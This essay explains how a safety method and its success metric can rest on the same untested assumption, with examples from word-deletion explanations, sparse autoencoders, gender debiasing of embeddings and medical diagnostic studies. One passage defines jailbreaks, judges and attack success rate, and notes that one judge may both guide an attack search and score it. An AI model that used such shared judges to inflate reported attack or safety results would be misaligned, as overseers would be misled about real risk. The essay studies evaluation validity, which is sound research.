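# When a safety method and its success metric rest on the same assumption

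## Methods, metrics and the missing answer key

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of the work consists of building techniques and testing how well they perform. These techniques include algorithms that explain a model's decisions, searches for prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards, and filters that block dangerous requests. Sometimes the test depends on the same unproved assumption as the technique, so the score can be high even if the assumption is false. This flaw is hard to detect from the score alone, and it occurs in otherwise largely unrelated parts of the field.

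A sentiment classifier can read a film review and return the probability that the review is positive. It might return 0.98 for "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", an example from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). A second program then lists the words that led to this result. It deletes one word at a time, reruns the classifier, and scores each word by how much the probability falls.

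The second program is the *method*, the technique being judged. The *target property* is what the method should achieve or find, in this case that the listed words are the ones the classifier used. Researchers call this property *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. A *metric* is a procedure that turns the method's output into a number. For example, we could delete the three top-ranked words together and measure the drop in probability. If the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.40, the *score* is 0.58.

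A results table shows only the score, which readers can easily mistake for the property it is meant to measure. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) stresses the difference: several metrics for explainable AI (XAI) may target one property and still lead to different conclusions. Its worked example is a deletion metric much like the one above, and one of the assumptions it lists is that removing parts of the input does not artificially break the model. Without its three adjectives, the review reads "This movie is and", so some of the 0.58 may come from the oddity of the leftover text.

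Two sensible metrics for one property can even disagree about which explanation is better. Write s(x) for the classifier's probability on a review x, and R for the words that an explanation picks out. Then:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where a large value counts as good;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where a small value counts as good.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The film is not bad" a score of 0.85 (all scores here are invented). One explanation picks out the word "not". Deleting it leaves "The film is bad", which might get 0.05, so comprehensiveness is an excellent 0.80. The word "not" alone might get 0.30, so sufficiency is a poor 0.55. A rival explanation picks out "film". Deleting that word might lower the score only to 0.80, for a comprehensiveness of 0.05, but "film" alone is neutral and might get 0.55, for a sufficiency of 0.30. "Not" is therefore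 the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and "film" is better by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between these two metrics, and between either of them and a third common one. It traces the disagreement to the explanation itself. A bare list of words doesn't specify whether the verdict depends on those words or whether they would be enough to produce it, so choosing a metric also means choosing between these readings.

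### Why nobody can look up the answer

Ordinary machine learning has an answer key. People label a few thousand reviews as positive or negative, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of labels it matches. To grade the explanation program in the same way, someone would need a list of the words that the classifier really used, and nobody has one. Anyone who holds the model can print out every parameter and intermediate value, but these don't come with an explanation of what they mean. Engineers specify how a network learns, while training determines what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Zhou and Shah call the checking of explanations "fundamentally ill-posed" on these grounds. People want an explanation because they can't get at the true reasoning, so they can't check the explanation against it.

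Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human judgement cannot supply the answer key, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. What people can judge is *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation looks to them. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness in just the cases where a safety researcher would most like to have the truth. For example, a skin-cancer detector mentioned by Zhou and Shah may work by picking up surgical markings in the photograph. A dermatologist asked to identify the relevant region will circle the lesion, so a correct explanation, which points to the markings, will be graded as wrong.

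An explanation's usefulness does not show that it reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would trust the nicer-looking explanations more and make better decisions as a result, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

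The same problem arises in interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept such as "words of praise". As Chanin observes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so researchers compare feature-finding tools on proxy metrics.

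The word "harmful" raises a different difficulty. A classifier presumably did something definite when it processed the review, even if nobody can describe it in plain words. But whether a chatbot's answer is harmful depends on a standard that somebody first has to set, and people set it differently. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes a field that lacks full consensus on how to define its safety categories, where laboratories often adopt their own taxonomies. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons why annotators disagree. Some misunderstand the task and label a whole exchange when the instructions concern only the reply. Some work from vague instructions, such as a ban on "offensive language" that does not specify whether a teacher may quote it. Others hold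 different views of what harm is, and training them in the task would not remove that disagreement.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model labelled pairs of prompts and responses. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other 103, and the model 163. The model agreed with the first person more closely than the two people agreed with each other, so a report of good agreement between model and human would be accurate for only one of the two people.

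An exact definition would make the labels consistent without making them right. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a rule that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule without error and learn nothing about safety. They therefore distinguish the criterion people care about from whatever is used in its place during an experiment. They call this criterion the "oracle" and liken it to an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. Experimenters generally have no direct access to the oracle.

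Hidden facts and unsettled standards are perhaps less distinct than they look. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, faithfulness also depends partly on a decision, because nobody can check a list of words for accuracy until someone has said what the list is supposed to mean. In practice, researchers score a substitute in both cases.

### The instruments

A handful of technical terms cover most of the methods and substitutes in use.

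*Ablation* means removing or replacing part of an input, or part of a model's internal activity, to see how the output changes. The word-deleting program ablates words, and a researcher can also ablate an internal value by setting it to zero. Researchers must choose how to ablate a word, since deleting it, replacing it with a blank placeholder and replacing it with a plausible synonym give the model different inputs.

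An *attribution* is a list of scores saying how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Deleting words one by one is one way to compute these scores. Other methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word's numerical encoding, or fit a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of a single review. Each method defines "contributed" differently, so the lists differ.

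A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, performs one task, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. Researchers don't know the true circuit in an ordinary model, so they usually test a proposed one with ablations. If the circuit is sufficient, the model should still perform the task with everything else ablated, and if it is necessary, ablating it should make the model fail. If researchers knew the true circuit, they wouldn't need these tests, because they could count how many of the proposed connections are real and how many of the real ones the proposal includes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one model trained to implement a known circuit so that methods can be scored this way.

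*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are a tool for finding features. Researchers use them because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a network that rewrites a model's activations, the internal values the model computes on an input, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a simple nonlinear function and most entries of z are zero. A decoder then reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training reduces the *reconstruction loss*, the squared difference between x and x̂, while keeping z sparse. Researchers hope that the dictionary entries will each match one real feature. The loss cannot measure whether they do, because nobody has a list of the real features.

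The remaining terms come from *red teaming*, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A common form is the jailbreak, a rewording of a forbidden request that gets a chatbot to comply. A *judge* is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as harmful or as a success. It can be as crude as a search for certain phrases. Chouldechova and colleagues write the judge as J(R; P), a function that returns 1 or 0 for a response R to a prompt P. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. If an attacker pursues 100 goals and the judge accepts 65, the ASR is 0.65. A stricter judge might accept only 40 of the same responses, which would lower the ASR to 0.40 even though the attack and the chatbot hadn't changed.

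### Who chooses the substitute

The people who build a method often also choose the metric used to judge it. Zhou and Shah describe how this happens with explanation tools. Researchers settle on a notion of what makes a word important, build an explainer around it, evaluate the explainer on one or more metrics, and claim it is better if it scores higher than older tools. In the running example, the notion is that a word matters if removing it changes the verdict. That leads easily to a program that removes words one at a time, and even more directly to a metric that removes the top three. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. The notion is the team's best account of what "mattering" means, so they would need some reason to test their work against a different one.

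Researchers usually introduce a metric for explanations in the same paper as an explanation method. This habit grew up partly as an improvement on relying on anecdotes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that had introduced explanation methods at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. But the metrics reflected researchers' own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg, surveying language-processing research in 2020, described tests of properties that the researchers believed good explanations should have, many of them unique to a single paper. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) tried to collect every automatic metric for explanations. Keyword searches missed many because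 they were introduced alongside methods and had no agreed vocabulary, so the team followed reference lists and assembled 362 papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one. They also found that some explanation methods optimise such a metric while producing the explanation, and flagged this as a risk of circularity.

In work on features, the metrics also inherit the method's assumptions, rather openly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents reconstruction accuracy and sparsity as the natural metrics for an SAE because the training loss already enforces both. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark built to widen the range of tests, the trade-off between the two has typically been the main evidence for new SAE designs. In red teaming, the method and the metric can share a piece of software. An attacker searching for a jailbreak often needs a judge to tell promising attempts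 from failures, and the definitions in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper explicitly allow the same judge to compute the attack success rate (ASR) later.

Common benchmarks give a method's builders less control over the metric, since a team cannot tailor a test that somebody else wrote. But the benchmark may still rest on the same assumption as the method. Comprehensiveness, for example, is a widely used metric that any team can adopt, but it works by removing words, so it shares an assumption with methods that do the same.

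The idea that a word matters only when its removal changes the verdict could also be wrong. Deleting "great" from the review about the great, superb and beautiful movie may well leave the probability unchanged, because the other two adjectives remain. The program would then give "great" a score near zero even if the classifier had relied on it heavily. Somebody who already accepts the idea will read a drop of 0.58 as success. But the drop shows only that removing certain words changes the verdict, which is how the program chose those words, so it may give a doubter no reason to accept the idea.

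## What it means to share an assumption

Suppose a student wants to find out whether objects expand when heated. She straps a mercury thermometer to an iron rod, heats them together, and records the rod's length at each temperature. The rod gets longer as the reading rises, which seems to confirm the hypothesis. Philosophers of science use this example because the thermometer works only if the hypothesis is true of mercury, since the reading rises when the mercury in the bulb expands and moves up the tube.

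Her experiment could have shown that iron and mercury behave differently, if the rod had stayed the same length while the mercury rose. But it can't show whether both expand with heat or both shrink with it, because the column and the rod would lengthen and shorten together either way.

With a different liquid, the same kind of test can confirm a false hypothesis. Suppose the student fills a thermometer with water and uses it to test whether water expands when heated. Water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0°C to 4°C, so the column drops as the water warms from 1°C to 3°C. She reads the drop as a fall in temperature, concludes that the water has cooled and shrunk, and counts this as another confirmation. The hypothesis is false over that range, but she could not have learned this from any reading, because she is comparing the volume of the water with itself.

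She can avoid this problem by checking her thermometer against one that works differently. A constant-volume gas thermometer keeps a gas in a fixed space and gives the temperature from its pressure, so it doesn't rely on a liquid expanding.

### The definition

Every measurement relies on theory, so that reliance can't be the fault in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that a thermometer reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if certain other claims about thermometers are true. This holds even if the nurse has never thought about those claims. According to the entry, the serious trouble arises in a narrower class of cases, where using the theory under test guarantees a confirming result.

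Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment, which measured the charge of the electron, falls outside that class. His assumption that charge comes in equal units helped motivate the measurements, but well-measured changes of half a unit would have counted against it. According to the same encyclopedia's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he observed between one and two thousand changes of charge, and every one was a single unit or a small multiple of it.

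A method and its metric share an assumption, in the sense that makes a good score uninformative, when four things hold:

1. The method picks an output because it satisfies some condition C.
2. The metric checks C, or something that C entails.
3. Getting from C to the target property takes a further claim A, roughly "whatever satisfies C has the target property".
4. Neither the method nor the metric tests A.

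For the program that explains the film-review classifier, C is that deleting the listed words lowers the probability. A is the assumption that a classifier used a word if and only if deleting it changes the verdict. The metric only deletes the words again, so it doesn't test A.

C rarely strictly entails a high score, and usually only makes one likely. For example, the program deletes words one at a time while the metric deletes three together, and three words can each matter individually but cancel out as a group. In the extreme case, *guaranteed agreement*, the score would be high even if the target property were absent. An *independent metric*, by contrast, can give a low score when A is false.

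### A test in probabilities

Since the fault comes in degrees, it helps to have a way of measuring it. Two numbers are enough: the chance of a high score if the claim about the method is true, and the chance of a high score if the claim is false. Bayes' rule turns them into the belief that a reader should hold after seeing a high score:

P(true | high) = P(high | true) P(true) / [P(high | true) P(true) + P(high | false) P(false)]

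Suppose a reader gives an explanation program a 0.5 probability of being faithful (all figures here are invented). On an independent metric, a faithful program might have a 0.9 chance of a high score and an unfaithful one a 0.2 chance. A high score would then raise the reader's probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. On a metric that shares the program's assumption, the chances might be 0.95 and 0.90. A high score would then raise the probability only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or 0.51, so the reader would learn almost nothing from it.

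More tests of the same kind hardly help. If each one gave separate evidence, it would take 28 high scores on the shared metric to match one high score on the independent metric. In practice 28 would not be enough, because the tests all depend on A. If A is false, a program that passed the first test will probably pass the rest.

In practice nobody knows the 0.90, but researchers can estimate it with a *null baseline*, a deliberately empty version of the method scored with the same metric. If lists of random words got high scores in 90 runs out of 100, a high score would be almost no evidence of faithfulness. A low score for random lists is less conclusive, because a program that is wrong in a more plausible way could still score well.

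### Why failure says more than success

A low score on the shared metric is more informative than a high one. A faithful program gets a low score with probability 0.05 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.10, so a low score takes the reader from 0.50 down to 0.33. The high score moved the same reader by about one percentage point. Arithmetic forces this imbalance. Averaged over the possible results, a reader's belief after a test has to equal the belief before it. Here a high score turns up 92.5% of the time, so it can't move belief far, and the rare low score has to balance it with a much bigger move. (A low score on the independent metric would move the reader further still, to 0.11.)

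If a team builds a method to satisfy C and the method fails a check on C, it has not done what they designed it to do. Anyone who accepts A must then count the failure against the claim that the method has the target property. Someone who doubts A can reply that the right answer might not satisfy C, but that hardly defends a method whose whole rationale was C.

Medical researchers know the same asymmetry. In *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, Worster and Carpenter (2008) discuss a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect failed shunts, tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain, in children. The study counted a shunt as failed if the neurosurgeon decided to operate on it, and the surgeons had undoubtedly used the scans in deciding. This should have made the scans look more accurate than they were, yet they still did rather poorly. Worster and Carpenter conclude that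 the bias matters little here, because the scans' true performance is probably even worse and the result was already unfavourable. The bias would have mattered a great deal if the scans had looked excellent.

Readers may see few failures of this kind, because researchers tend to investigate them before publishing. Schindler's *Theory-laden experimentation* describes how scientists search harder for errors when an experiment contradicts a well-supported theory, and stop searching sooner when it agrees. When one group reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, other physicists immediately suspected a mistake. Schindler defends this habit when the theory has the right kind of independent support, as relativity had, but an untested assumption has no such support. A team that accepts every high score as a finding but dismisses every low score as a bug will discard its most informative results.

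### A worked case: removing gender from word vectors

A *word embedding* represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from their training text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016) reports that an embedding trained on Google News articles completed the title's analogy with "homemaker".

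Their remedy starts from a gender direction g, a vector of length 1 that points roughly from "she" to "he". They define the gender bias of a word w as its projection on g, written w · g. Ignoring sign, the larger the projection, the more biased the word. To debias a neutral word such as "nurse", they subtract the projection:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

By the same definition, the bias of the new vector is

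w′ · g = w · g − (w · g)(g · g) = w · g − w · g = 0,

because g has length 1 and so g · g = 1. The result is zero for every word in every embedding. It would also be zero if g were a random direction with no connection to gender, which gives a null baseline with a perfect score. In the terms of the definition, C is a zero projection on g, the target property is freedom from gender bias, and A is the claim that all the gender bias lies along g.

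A toy embedding with two coordinates shows how A can fail. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction, and "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.9) and "captain" is (0.5, −0.7). Debiasing sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8), (0, 0.9) and (0, −0.7). All three words now count as unbiased, but the second coordinate still separates the female stereotypes from the male one.

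Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that real embeddings behave like this. They examined the 2016 method, which they call hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe, an embedding trained from scratch to put most gender information in the last coordinate, which users can then drop. The papers introducing the two methods had reported large reductions in bias, measured by projection on the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg instead took the words that had leaned most strongly male or female before debiasing and tested whether the debiased vectors still revealed which way each word had leaned.

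| Test | Hard debiasing, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 1,000 words into two clusters: share that match their original lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Train a classifier on 1,000 words: accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation of a word's original lean with the gender lean of its nearest neighbours | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
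| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means an ordinary embedding trained on the same text. Guessing would get about 50% on the first two tests. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Subtracting one direction barely changes most distances between neutral words. Male and female names also kept their stereotyped associations, for example with career and family words.

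Gonen and Goldberg also needed the old gender direction, g, to label words as male-leaning or female-leaning. But their tests don't depend on A, the claim that no bias lies outside g. They relied on g only as an indicator of bias, which is a weaker assumption. If debiasing had removed every trace of gender, their classifier would have performed no better than chance.

Gonen and Goldberg's results don't show how much discrimination would follow. They suggest that a program screening job applications could learn from the leftover cues to favour men, but they did not build one. They also credit the 2016 work as a "perfect solution to the problem of removing the gender direction". Bolukbasi and colleagues had aimed both to place neutral words at equal distances from pairs like "he" and "she" and to reduce gender associations among the neutral words themselves. Zero projection is relevant to the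 first aim. According to Gonen and Goldberg, an extended version of the paper mentioned the second problem as "indirect bias" but did not measure how much of it remained after debiasing.

Researchers now study the general problem as *concept erasure*, which means removing an attribute such as gender from a model's internal representations while keeping the rest useful. A common check is to train a new classifier after the erasure and see whether it can recover the attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) scores methods this way, with chance accuracy as the ideal.

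The choice of classifier can reintroduce the shared assumption. Linear concept erasure assumes that anyone trying to recover the concept will use a linear predictor, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates. A team that uses this method and then tests it with a linear classifier will get a reassuring score whether or not the assumption is right. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover the concept after linear projection. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) says that existing erasure methods in general remain vulnerable to nonlinear attack, and offers a new method meant to resist it.

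### Same formula, same instrument, correlated errors

Hard debiasing shows the fault in its most severe grade, in which the method and the metric use the *same formula*. The method sets a quantity to zero and the metric reads off that quantity. A milder version arises when training pushes a quantity in some direction and the metric then reports it, as when researchers judge a sparse autoencoder by the reconstruction loss that it was trained to reduce. The score can then be poor, but only because the training went badly. Algebra or a batch of random inputs will usually expose a shared formula. (In work on inverse problems, where researchers infer hidden causes from measured effects, using one model both to simulate the test data and to analyse them has the name "inverse crime".)

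When the method and the metric share the *same instrument*, they do different calculations but rely on one measuring device, so any error in the device affects both. The student's iron rod is one example. Another well-known example, from biology, is the mesosome, a fold of membrane that biologists of the 1950s and 1960s saw inside bacteria and took for a real part of the cell. As Schindler recounts, researchers replicated the finding many times over several years. In the mid-1970s biologists decided that the folds were artefacts of the techniques used to prepare the samples, which each replication had repeated.

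*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (2013) describes a purer case. The three studies set out to validate a police procedure that relies on a field sobriety test to diagnose impairment. All three also used that test as their standard for whether a person was impaired, and none reported its false positive rate. If the test mistakes a clumsy sober person for an impaired one, such a study counts the mistake as a correct diagnosis.

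Researchers can check for this form of the fault by using a different instrument. *Experiment in Physics* summarises an argument by the philosopher Ian Hacking about small dense bodies that appear as dots in images of cells. The same pattern of dots appears under ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, among others. These instruments work on different physical principles and have different flaws, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all produced the same false dots. Repeated images from one microscope would not support this argument, because the same flaw could produce the dots each time.

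*Correlated errors* are harder to find because the method and the metric have separate formulas and instruments but still tend to go wrong on the same cases. Suppose a safety filter sorts 100 messages into harmful and harmless and gets 80 right. A judge, built separately, also gets 80 right, and researchers score the filter by how often it agrees with the judge. If both get the same k messages wrong, they agree on 60 + 2k messages. When the errors are unrelated, k will be about 4, and the filter's apparent accuracy is 68%, below its true accuracy of 80%. When the errors are identical, k is 20, and the apparent accuracy is 100%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) gives the same rule for medical tests. An imperfect standard of truth makes a test look worse if the errors are independent and better if they are correlated.

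The researchers can't tell from the agreement rate which situation they are in. An agreement of 80% would be exactly right if k were 10, but they can learn k only by finding out the truth about some messages in another way. Replacing the judge helps only if the new one makes different mistakes, and two judges from different suppliers may still have learned from similar examples.

### Faults that look similar

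In *train–test leakage*, examples from the test also appear in the training data. A classifier may then score 99% on film reviews because it has memorised their labels. The metric is sound and the labels are correct, so fresh reviews will expose the problem. They will also expose *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidental details of its training data. A method and its metric can share an assumption without either problem. After hard debiasing, for example, the projection is zero even for a word the researchers had never looked at, so testing new words would not expose the shared assumption.

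Fresh data also fixes the usual form of *double dipping*, or circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give an example from neuroscience. A treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons. The researchers then split the neurons by how active they were beforehand, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Pure noise can produce this pattern, because neurons that happened to be unusually quiet or active at the first measurement tend to be closer to average at the second. If the researchers choose the groups from one set of measurements and compare them on another, the false effect should disappear.

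Makin and Orban de Xivry also describe a variant that borders on a shared formula. Researchers correlate each neuron's activity after the treatment with its change in activity, which is calculated as "after minus before", so the "after" value is on both sides of the comparison. If the two measurements are unrelated noise of equal spread, the correlation will be about 0.71. Repeating the analysis on new neurons would give about the same correlation, because it comes from the subtraction. A second, separate measurement of the activity after treatment would help.

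*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Suppose a company counts user complaints to track how often its chatbot does harm. The count works reasonably well until managers earn bonuses for lowering it and somebody moves the complaint form to a page that few users find. The chatbot's safety filter didn't rely on any assumption about complaints, and the count tracked harm until the bonuses gave people a reason to manipulate it. When a method and its metric share an assumption, the metric can mislead without any such pressure. Debiasing one vector a single time, with no tuning and nothing to gain, still gives a projection of zero. Hiding the metric from the developers would be a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, but it would not help here, because a team that had never heard of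 the metric could build its method on the same assumption. The two faults can occur together, for instance when a team optimises a score for months and then reports it as the main result.

A closer parallel in medicine is *incorporation bias*, which occurs when the result of the test under study is part of the standard the test is checked against. The Catalog of Bias, a reference work on errors in health research, gives the example of studies of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, that included the PSA result among the criteria for deciding who had the disease.

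The diagnosis of heart attacks shows how hard the problem is to avoid. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors rely on troponin levels to diagnose heart attacks. A study of a new troponin test therefore compares it with a diagnosis that already depends on troponin. *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* (2017) notes that no independent gold standard exists for heart attacks caused by a ruptured plaque and a clot in a coronary artery. Knowing the troponin result can also influence how doctors read other tests. Worster and Carpenter observe that doctors are much more likely to find signs of a restricted blood supply on a heart tracing once they know that troponin is high.

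*Clinical performance of the next generation Elecsys Troponin T high-sensitivity Gen 6* (2026) describes a large trial and treats the circularity as integral to all such studies. As a partial remedy, an independent committee makes the diagnoses without seeing the new test's results. This removes the incorporation but not the shared assumption, since the diagnosis still depends on troponin. Kidney disease, for example, can raise troponin without a heart attack, so the committee and the new test might both be wrong about the same patient. A study can also have incorporation without a shared assumption. For example, a panel might diagnose by majority from five tests that work on different principles, one of which is the test under study, and the other four can outvote it.

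*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) compared 487 studies of medical tests, 24 of which had incorporation. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was 1.4 times as high in studies with incorporation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8. The median ratio across the meta-analyses was 30. For a test that is equally good at detecting disease and ruling it out, a ratio of 30 means being right about 85% of the time, and multiplying it by 1.4 raises that to about 87%. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 82% to 90%, so the data are compatible with either no inflation or a substantial amount. A small average would make sense, because a medical diagnosis usually draws on several kinds of evidence and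 the test under study supplies only some of it, whereas the debiasing metric uses only the quantity that the method has already set to zero.

Researchers can sometimes argue about the size of the bias in a particular study. *Comparison of Troponin in a Prehospital Blood Sample and Risk Scores* (2026) tested whether troponin in blood taken before patients reached hospital predicts the later diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.916, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with the condition had a higher level than a randomly chosen patient without it 91.6% of the time. Troponin measured in hospital, which did contribute to the diagnosis, had an AUROC of only 0.821. If circularity fully explained these results, the hospital measurement should have done better, so the early sample probably does help predict the diagnosis. The paper still advises caution about the absolute figures.

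Finally, a metric can be *invalid*, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. The rule against the word "hibiscus" is invalid, but no attack method rests on it. If dangerous and harmless responses each have a 0.01 chance of breaking the rule, the ratio between the two chances is 1, so the result is as uninformative as a guaranteed high score. But an attacker who used this metric would see a success rate near zero and soon ask what was wrong with it. A shared assumption produces the high scores people hoped for, so they have less reason to question the metric.

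A metric can still be valid when it shares an assumption with the method. Mercury does expand when heated, so the student's thermometer gives correct temperatures and her conclusion about the iron rod is true. But she can't cite her experiment as evidence that mercury expands, because she assumed that when she used the thermometer.

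## Input attributions scored by removing inputs

The program that deletes words from a film review and records each drop in probability uses a standard explanation method, *occlusion*. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its chosen class on a review x of L words, and let x∖i be the same review without word i. Occlusion gives word i the score

e_i = f(x) − f(x∖i).

Researchers usually grade such scores by deleting words as well. Zhou and Shah trace the common metrics to one principle, that changing an important word should have a large effect on the prediction. The metrics differ in what they delete and what they compute afterwards:

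- *deletion rank correlation* = ρ(d, e), where d_i = f(x) − f(x∖i) is the drop from deleting word i alone, and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones;
- *top-word flip* = 1 if deleting the highest-scoring word changes the classifier's decision, and 0 if it doesn't;
- *comprehensiveness* = the average of f(x) − f(x without the top l words) over l = 0, 1, …, L;
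- *sufficiency* = the average of f(x) − f(the top l words alone) over the same values of l.

These versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency average over l, so nobody has to decide how many words count as important. Both metrics come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people marked the words that support each answer.

### A perfect score by definition

Zhou and Shah prove that no explanation can score higher than occlusion on deletion rank correlation or on top-word flip. For rank correlation, the drop d_i and the occlusion score e_i are the same expression, so the metric compares a list with itself and the result is 1, the maximum. For top-word flip, occlusion's top word is the one whose deletion lowers the probability most, so deleting it will flip the decision if deleting any single word can.

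The flip half of the theorem holds strictly only for two classes. With three, deleting one word might lower the chosen class to 0.40 but leave it ahead of two rivals at 0.30, while deleting another lowers it only to 0.45 but puts it behind a rival at 0.55. The rank-correlation half holds for any number of classes and any classifier, so occlusion would also score 1 on an untrained network or a function that returned arbitrary numbers, provided the drops were not all equal. The fault is that the method and the metric use the same formula, as with hard debiasing and projection on the gender direction.

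A very bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a model has three inputs, each present or absent. Its output is 0.9 if x1 or x2 is present, plus 0.1 if x3 is present. With all three present, the output is 1.0. Deleting only x1 or only x2 changes nothing, because the other is still present. Deleting only x3 lowers the output to 0.9. Occlusion therefore returns (0, 0, 0.1). This explanation has a deletion rank correlation of 1, even though it ranks the minor input first and gives the two major ones no credit.

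SHAP, a popular alternative, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here x1 contributes 0.9 when it is added before x2 and nothing when it is added after, so it gets 0.45. The three attributions are (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). They seem to describe the model fairly, but their deletion rank correlation is −1, the worst possible.

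Comprehensiveness does catch occlusion's mistake, because it also deletes inputs together. In occlusion's order (x3, x1, x2), the drops after zero, one, two and three deletions are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, which average 0.30. In the order x1, x2, x3 they are 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.475. Swapping x1 and x2 makes no difference, so the six possible orders reduce to three:

| Order of importance | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
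|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.475 | 0.300 |
| x3, x1, x2 (occlusion) | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The order x1, x3, x2 is the worst of the three by comprehensiveness and the best by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues proved that such reversals are possible. Comprehensiveness even ranks this order below occlusion's, although this order at least starts with an input that matters. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) states the underlying objection to removal metrics in general, which is that when either of two inputs is enough for the prediction, whichever one the evaluator removes first will look useless.

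Mistakes like this could affect people who are refused credit. Lenders in the United States must state their principal reasons for a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues note that researchers have proposed using attribution methods to write these statements. If x1 and x2 were two records of the same unpaid debt, and f were the probability of refusal, an applicant given occlusion's explanation would learn only about x3.

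Other metrics favour particular methods in the same way. With *infidelity*, which Shanklin and colleagues also examine, the favoured method depends on which inputs the evaluator deletes. The evaluator adds up the deleted inputs' scores and takes the squared difference between that sum and the actual drop in the model's output. If the evaluator deletes one input at a time, occlusion's infidelity is zero by definition, while SHAP's averages 0.135 in the example. If the evaluator deletes x1 and x2 together, SHAP's scores add up to 0.9, which is exactly the actual drop, while occlusion's add up to zero.

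*Completeness* favours SHAP. It requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and on a blank one. Shapley values do this for any model. Here they sum to 1.0, while the occlusion scores sum to 0.1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that when researchers use completeness as a metric, methods with this property "pass trivially".

### Occlusion on film reviews

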